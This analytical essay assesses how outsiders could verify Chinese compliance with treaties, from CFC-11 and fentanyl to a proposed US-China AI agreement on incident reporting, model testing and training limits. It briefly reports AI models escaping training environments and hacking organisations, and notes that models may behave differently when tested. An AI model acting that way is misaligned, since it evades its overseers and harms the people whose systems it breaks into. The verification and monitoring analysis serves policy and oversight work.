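American evidence about Chinese chemical companies leaves the government's role unclear. In 2023 US prosecutors charged Hubei Amarvel Biotech, a chemical company in Wuhan, after undercover agents bought fentanyl precursors from it, and a New York jury convicted two of its staff in early 2025. The case shows that a Chinese exporter was willing to sell to people who said they were making fentanyl, but not that officials knew. In April 2024 a US House committee on competition with China alleged that the Chinese government had paid tax rebates on exports of fentanyl materials, which Beijing denied. Any rebates might have been a deliberate subsidy, or the tax office might have refunded whole categories of chemicals without checking how buyers used them.

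Fentanyl has been part of a trade dispute between the United States and China since February 2025, when Trump imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods over it. He doubled the tariff in March, and China published a white paper defending its record. After the two presidents met in South Korea that October, Washington cut the tariff back to 10%, and in November China began to require licences for exports of 13 drug precursors to the United States, Mexico and Canada. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind the tariff did not authorise tariffs, so Washington could no longer use that tariff to put pressure on China.

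The bargaining made the evidence harder to judge, because Washington had a reason to find Chinese efforts inadequate while it wanted to keep the tariff and a reason to praise them once it had struck a deal. Deaths had already begun to fall before the tariff was imposed in February 2025, to about 48,000 in 2024. The tariff could not have caused that decline, just as the 2015 agreement could not have caused a fall in hacking that began in 2014. Possible causes include scarcer precursors, wider use of the overdose antidote naloxone, fighting among Mexican cartels and the earlier deaths of many of the heaviest users. Nobody has convincingly separated the effects of these causes.

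China therefore seems to have kept its 2019 promise as worded, though the supply of fentanyl continued. Its later promises on precursors are harder to assess because outsiders see few of the shipments and the chemicals also have legitimate buyers.

### Unwilling or unable

The three cases differ in who had to obey and in what outsiders could measure without China's help.

| | CFC-11 | Commercial hacking | Fentanyl |
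|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to stop | Small foam makers and hidden chemical plants | Army and intelligence units, contractors | Drug makers, later chemical exporters |
| Independent evidence | Air stations abroad | Break-ins seen by security companies; secret intelligence | Seizures, tests of drug samples, deaths |
| China's reply to accusations | Denial, then admission and inspections | Denial | Pointed to the 2019 rule; later added controls |
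| Verdict | Large violations, mostly ended | Open | Rule largely kept, trade moved to precursors |

Air monitoring stations settled the CFC-11 case because they measured the banned gas itself and kept measuring after China said it had acted, so sceptics did not have to trust the inspection figures. In the hacking case, each side could dismiss the other's evidence, because FireEye's customers were not a random sample, the Justice Department kept its best sources secret, and China published nothing. The fentanyl evidence was stronger than the hacking evidence but weaker than the air measurements. Seizure and death figures are public, but they reflect the whole trade, including Mexican production and American drug use, and China had promised to control only part of it.

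It takes different evidence to tell whether a government is unwilling or unable to enforce its rules. There is a strong case that China was unable to enforce its ban on CFC-11. Yang explains that about 50 companies make China's ozone-depleting chemicals, under quotas and frequent inspection, while the foam industry consists of many small firms. The CFC-11 reached these firms already mixed into a liquid ingredient, so inspectors had to test the liquid to find it. New fire and energy rules for buildings had raised demand for foam just as the legal substitute became scarcer and more expensive. The state gained nothing obvious from the cheating and risked its reputation in a treaty that had paid it well.

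The government's next steps also fit the view that it had been unable, rather than unwilling, to stop the trade. It targeted the raw material, carbon tetrachloride, which came from only 16 companies, instead of trying to watch every foam maker. From June 2019 it kept inspectors at all 16 around the clock in two-week shifts, and it ordered the companies to install meters that report output online. Emissions were already falling by then, but a government that secretly welcomed the trade would hardly have blocked its supply of raw material.

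Inability to enforce rules is partly a matter of choice, however. Yang writes that strict enforcement in the foam industry would not have been cost-effective, which means that officials had reasonably decided to spend their effort elsewhere. According to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*, ministry officials denied any regulatory vacuum. A few months later, their delegation admitted that monitoring was weak. A foreign partner could not have learned of the weakness from the ministry until someone else had measured its effects.

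China's record on fentanyl shows both unwillingness and incapacity. Its enforcement of the 2019 rule suggests that its police can disrupt a trade when they decide to, so incapacity was probably not the only reason it was slow to control precursors. But its chemical industry is enormous, and a licence system for 13 chemicals doesn't cover the substitutes that traffickers will look for, as they did each time before. A partner who wants less fentanyl would have to bargain over each new chemical or persuade China to control precursors as a class, as it did with the drug.

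The remedies differ too, so the distinction matters for later agreements, including those proposed for AI. Detectors, training and money help a government that cannot find its offenders. If its own agencies are the offenders, only exposure or outside penalties are likely to work. Treating a weak regulator as a cheat can also backfire, because accusations can lead it to deny a problem that it might otherwise have helped to trace. But the Chinese delegation's anger at EIA in July 2018 delayed its admission of the problem by four months at most, and EIA was a guest at official Chinese events by 2019.

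The Montreal Protocol may soon provide a harder test of China's compliance. Since 2022 scientists have reported unexpected emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and China is again a suspected source. HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, whose manufacturers are among the large, licensed producers that officials inspect often. If the gas does come from those plants, Beijing will find it much harder to blame workshops it didn't know about.

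## Judging compliance with an AI agreement

The Montreal Protocol named a gas, so scientists abroad knew what to look for. The understandings on AI between China and the United States are less specific. As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed to hold talks and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has publicly accepted a detailed limit on what its companies may build or release.

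### What the two governments have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026, but reports disagree on the outcome. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the governments had agreed to a new round of talks but announced few details. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the leaders had discussed a dialogue without formalising it.

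The commitments became firmer in September. On the 20th the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Both governments published the outcome after Xi's state visit to Washington that week. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes a White House fact sheet that promises a dialogue on "risks and benefits", to meet next by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists the same two items, but uses "artificial intelligence" instead of Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Because the two accounts match, this is the best-documented part of the talks. Berkowitz notes,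 though, that it is unclear which incidents would justify a message or what it would have to contain.

Accounts of the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November differ. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China's official account has a single line on AI: the two countries should communicate more, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans to take part in any military decision made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The line that Thorbecke quotes from China's account does not mention military decisions, and neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026),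 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The military understanding may be the most important item on the list, and it is the hardest to check. An outside observer of a drone strike could not tell whether an officer had approved it. Outsiders would have the same trouble checking Xi's agreement with Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. For now, a government could clearly break its word only by refusing to talk or failing to open the channel, and the other side would quickly notice either.

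### Four possible obligations

A fuller agreement might require each country to report AI incidents, test models before release, keep certain capabilities from the public, or limit large training runs, all of which have advocates. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared incident reporting. Amodei also wanted governments to develop ways to verify each other's commitments, starting with small ones such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

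The table matches each obligation with the evidence that foreigners could gather without help from Chinese regulators. The delays are rough judgements.

| Obligation | Best outside evidence | Delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | Victims, security companies, leaks | Days to months | Incidents inside a developer's own network |
| Test models before release | Documents published with the model; product tests | Same day for documents, weeks for tests | Poor tests; models for internal use |
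| Keep certain capabilities from the public | Product tests, especially of downloadable weights | Days to weeks | Private access; abilities that testers fail to draw out |
| Limit large training runs | Power use, satellite images, chip records, insiders | Months, or never | Small, scattered or rented computing |

Outsiders would learn of unreported incidents mainly from victims. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* recounts how a swarm of OpenAI models escaped from its training environment in July 2026 and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If a Chinese model did the same to a foreign company, the company could alert others within days. An escape that stayed inside a Chinese developer's network would have no victim abroad, and outsiders might never hear of it.

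A year without reports on the channel would be hard to interpret. Anthropic found out only later that its models had compromised three organisations that July, and a government cannot report incidents its companies have not noticed. The lack of reports could mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed an incident, that officials thought it too small to mention, or that they hid it.

The two governments could estimate how much goes unreported, because each would hold a list of the incidents that the other side reported and a list of those it found by itself. If reporting and independent discovery are unrelated, then:

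**estimated total = incidents reported × incidents found independently ÷ incidents on both lists**

Suppose China reports eight incidents in a year, American investigators find ten, and four appear on both lists. China reported four of the investigators' ten, or 40%. If it reported 40% of all incidents, there were 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20. But an attack with a foreign victim is easier for investigators to find and harder for China to hide, so the lists would overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimated total would be too low. The 40% is therefore closer to an upper limit on China's reporting rate.

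Earlier hotlines between the US and China often failed when needed. Lim and Kok write that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing declined a Pentagon call during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis. The caller can tell when a call is declined, so a duty to answer is easier to check than a duty to report.

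Pre-release testing would leave more documents for outsiders to check. They could see on release day whether a safety report accompanied the model. The CAC's list would show whether the service had completed its filing, but the official tests for that filing mostly cover content. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently by Chinese developers, between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a published safety report. Developers may have tested the other models without publishing a report. Practice is also changing fast. Tencent recently published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of frontier risks, and DeepSeek asked an outside evaluator to study the risk of people losing control of its V4 Pro model.

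Product tests would add indirect evidence within weeks. But if an agreement only required testing, a developer could find faults and release the model anyway, as the companies' pledges already allow. The agreement would also need to set a pass mark for release.

To make the duty to test easier to check, an agreement could require the developer to send the other government a digital fingerprint of its test report before a release. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file. It does not reveal the contents, but it changes if anyone alters a word. An inspector who later read the report could use the fingerprint to confirm that the developer had written it before the release, but not to judge the quality of the tests. The check would not cover a model that the company used only internally unless the duty covered internal use too.

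A promise to keep certain capabilities from the public is the easiest of the four to check, because any breach would be public. Foreign testers can run downloadable weights on their own machines as soon as they are released. Some Chinese companies already hold capabilities back without a treaty. Besides Moonshot's curbs on hacking, Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed, according to Thorbecke.

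Showing that a model has a capability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. A model that fails to build an exploit in a laboratory test may succeed for someone with better prompts, or after extra training. Both governments would have to agree on the tasks and on the success rate that counts as a breach, or each would pick tests that cleared its own companies. Testers would also miss a dangerous service that a company offered only to selected customers or to the state. Detection would often come too late, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

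Limits on training runs are the hardest to check, since training happens indoors and yields no product until it ends. The size of a run is:

**operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of capacity used**

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 chips for about 29 days, or 10,000 chips for about 290 days. A centre with 100,000 chips needs well over 100 megawatts of power, so satellites could spot the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines months before the run began. But the centre also uses power to answer customers' questions, so its heat shows only that its chips are busy, whereas sulphur dioxide over a power plant shows what the plant emitted.

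Outsiders could not judge compliance by watching Chinese territory alone, because Chinese organisations can rent computing power in data centres abroad. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in November 2026 partly for this reason. A developer could also divide a training run between several sites. If the company released the finished model, it would offer a clue months later, but a surprisingly strong model could also result from better methods on permitted hardware.

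### Combining weak evidence

Little of this evidence would settle the question of compliance by itself. Bayes' rule shows how far each piece should move an observer's opinion. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)**

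Suppose an observer wants to know whether China enforces a duty under the agreement strictly or laxly, and starts by giving each a 50% chance, a figure invented for this example. A year passes with no published penalty. Then outsiders find a breach that seems to have gone unpunished.

| Evidence | Chance if strict | Chance if lax | Ratio | Probability of strict enforcement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
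| None yet | – | – | – | 50% |
| No published penalty | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 44% |
| Unpunished breach found by outsiders | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 21% |

A year without published penalties barely changes the estimated probability that enforcement is strict, because strict Chinese regulators would often publish nothing too. If the regulator were known to publish nearly every penalty, such a year might be 10% likely under strict enforcement and 80% likely under lax enforcement. It would then cut the probability of strict enforcement from 50% to 11%. Learning the disclosure rate can therefore be more useful than counting penalties for another year.

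The breach is stronger evidence, since strict regulators leave fewer breaches for foreigners to find. It is still not decisive, because regulators may have punished it without outsiders seeing. An observer who thinks strict regulators usually act in private might put the chance at 40% instead of 20%, and would end up at 34%.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. Using the table's figures, someone who began 80% confident in strict enforcement would end at 51%, and someone who began at 20% would end at 6%. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same facts. Later evidence can raise the probability again. The table gives a published penalty a 30% chance in a year of strict enforcement and a 10% chance in a year of lax enforcement. If a penalty were published the following year, the odds of strict enforcement would triple and the probability would return to 44%.

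Multiplying the ratios works only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose three newspapers report the unpunished breach, all citing the same laboratory. An observer who counted the breach three times would multiply by one-third three times and conclude that strict enforcement was only 3% likely, when the correct figure is still 21%. Press reports about the filing test could lead to the same mistake, because several outlets repeated the account of one employee in Hangzhou. So could reports of the military understanding from Shenzhen, which go back to Bessent.

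Sources can also overlap in part. A second laboratory might confirm the breach with its own staff but the same public benchmark. Once the first result is known, a confirmation is likely under either strict or lax enforcement, at perhaps 90% and 95% respectively. It would lower the estimated probability of strict enforcement only from 21% to about 20%. A different kind of evidence, such as a dated disclosure in a prospectus, would usually be more informative than another test of the same product.

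The calculation also cannot show whether enforcement is lax because a government does not want to catch offenders or because it cannot find them, which was hard to tell in the cases of CFC-11 and fentanyl.

### The argument over trust

Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley would put the starting odds of Chinese compliance far below even. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a prevailing assumption that cooperation with Beijing on frontier AI risks is impossible. Those who share it can cite the dispute over the 2015 hacking promise and an accusation made on 8 September 2026 by three US agencies, including the National Security Agency. The agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the charge groundless.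 Even if it is true, the copying is evidence of the firms' general conduct, not of a broken AI agreement.

The sceptics' strategic argument does not depend on China's record. If a secret training run could give one country a lasting advantage, a country that kept its promise could lose far more than it would gain from a deal that worked. Even a small chance of undetected cheating might then be reason enough to refuse a deal. This objection is strong against unverified limits on training but much weaker against rules on public releases, because foreign laboratories can test those releases.

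In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", under which each country makes its own systems safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now. The two governments would instead share information about threats and ways of testing for dangerous capabilities. He accepts that some shared knowledge would also make models more capable, but he would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary.

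Talks would also help each side see what the other was doing. Sheehan argues that officials who know nothing about the other country's safeguards will assume the worst and race harder. He does not expect American negotiators to believe a Chinese official who says Beijing takes a risk seriously. But detailed discussion often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards, which is useful evidence even though it guarantees nothing. He would keep chip export controls out of the talks, because a safety measure offered half-heartedly as a concession would not work.

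The case for visibility has support outside Carnegie. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), from the University of Technology Sydney, argues that the United States can have a security interest in AI safety talks without trusting China or slowing its own development. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, told an audience in July that talking lets Washington see China's successes and failures. According to Chow, she also mentioned understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Remarks like that give Beijing a reason to share little. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has already warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country.

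Self-interest will lead a country to act only on the dangers its leaders recognise. Thorbecke thinks the Communist Party has little reason to tolerate AI that escapes supervision because it wants control, which is plausible. But Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese models are advanced enough to meet the kind of risk that worries American developers, and suggested that they may need to speed up before they can "feel the risks". If China saw the danger later than America, it would also act later. Sheehan concedes parallel efforts might not be enough.

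Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that cooperation should start with verification, although the usual advice is to rebuild trust first. Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections while the two sides distrusted each other. For AI, Dong proposes replicable third-party tests before release and tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography could prove some facts to outsiders without revealing the model's weights or data.

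Dong also criticises Washington, arguing that American institutions write most of the standards for what counts as a dangerous frontier model, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools for protecting American firms. Dong still admits that a Chinese safety pledge without external verification gives Washington little assurance. Dong adds that models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, problems that arms inspectors did not face. A single certificate would therefore be of little use, so Dong wants continuous checks that both sides design together.

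The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, takes a more hopeful view of China's position. Its July 2026 memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, collects official and academic statements as signs that China wants to coordinate. They include Xi's call that month for measures to "forestall loss of control" and a 2023 speech in which China's UN ambassador said that mankind must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. The memo also quotes scientists such as Yi Zeng, who has warned of human extinction.

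These statements are good evidence that the subject is open for discussion in Beijing but poor evidence of future compliance, since a government that meant to cheat could make the same speeches. Many are also calls for global rules under the United Nations, which is a different aim from a bilateral treaty with inspectors. The memo focuses on encouraging signals, so it leaves out Beijing's objections to measures that would slow Chinese companies. Its academic sources are also not all independent of one another. It quotes Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre where Dong works. Sun Chenghao, who told Lim and Kok that an alert system did not require strategic trust, works there too. Their three favourable opinions should count for less than three from separate institutions.

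Actions that require effort or sacrifice are more informative than speeches. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, explicitly covers loss of control, and officials have announced plans for a law on the whole life cycle of AI. If that law gave regulators power over models before release, a foreign partner could at least monitor compliance with a duty under Chinese law.

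### Checks that do not rely on Chinese regulators

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rely on monitoring rather than on trust in speeches. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities.

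That cluster limit, though tiny beside data centres with 100,000 chips, is low enough that clusters below it could not break the ban in any useful time. At 40% use, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. The rules would be a heavy burden, stopping runs far smaller than those behind today's leading models and requiring thousands of universities and companies to give up control of their hardware. The draft would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, which is harder to verify than chips because researchers can do much of it on paper or on small machines.

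Most verification proposals start with chips. Few companies can make advanced ones, so governments could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Export records alone would not cover all of China's chips. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories and some way to account for chips that companies bought or smuggled before the register began.

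Inspectors could then visit declared data centres and compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the register. If they picked 300 from a list of 100,000 and found all 300 in place, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were missing. This would catch a company that had quietly moved chips elsewhere, but it would not reveal a site full of chips that nobody had registered. Satellites, power records and informants could help find such sites.

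Inspectors who find the chips still need to know what they compute. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes one way to find out. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. The developer would keep records of how it trained the model, and inspectors could check whether the recorded training would produce the snapshot. If the developer had secretly run a larger training job, some snapshots would not match the training it declared.

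The developer would not want to hand those records to a rival government. Inspectors could instead run their checks inside a sealed computer that both sides had examined, which would release only an answer such as "within the limit". Cryptographic proofs could in principle do the same without a sealed computer. The sealed computer could also test a model for dangerous capabilities while its weights stayed with the developer. But each government would suspect the other of tampering with the hardware, so they would have to design and build it together.

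*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Layers help because a cheat has to evade all of them. If each of the six had a 30% chance of catching a violation, and they were fully independent, together they would catch it 88% of the time. The chance would be much lower if one spy could disable three of the layers, or if three relied on the same forged register.

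Some of this could begin soon after a political decision, because satellite images, product tests, site visits and serial-number checks use existing skills. Secure chips are on sale, but their makers designed them mainly to protect customers' data from thieves and cloud operators, not to resist a state that owns the building they are in. Baker and colleagues judged that many of the technologies still needed to be built or stress-tested, and in August 2026 Dong described verifiable safety as still at an early stage. Inspectors could therefore use existing tools to check a limited agreement on public releases, but they could not yet check a cap on secret training with much confidence.

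### How American compliance looks from Beijing

China would have the same problem judging American promises. The United States has no formal AI law, and its review of models before release is nominally voluntary, according to the German Marshall Fund. A Chinese researcher who counted penalties under an American AI statute would find none. If the researcher also saw no punishment for the summer's escapes by American models, the invented figures above would again give a 21% chance of strict enforcement. That estimate could be wrong because American officials, like Chinese ones, may press companies in private.

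Trump's statements make the record harder to interpret. On 24 September, the day Xi visited the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was the guardrail. Late the next night, the White House announced the incident channel. Dong complains that when Americans certify a model as safe, outsiders learn little about whether the developer made the assessment itself.

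Beijing has some advantages as an observer, because Chinese officials can learn a good deal about American companies' unreleased models from public disclosures. Employees resign in public and talk to reporters, and Anthropic has warned investors about existential risks in its prospectus.

China is worse placed than the United States to test the other side's models. American agencies can download Chinese weights and examine them for as long as they like. The strongest American models are closed, so a Chinese tester would need an account, would face the developer's filters and could lose access at any time. A rule giving both sides equal access for testing would therefore require more of Anthropic and OpenAI than of DeepSeek or Zhipu.
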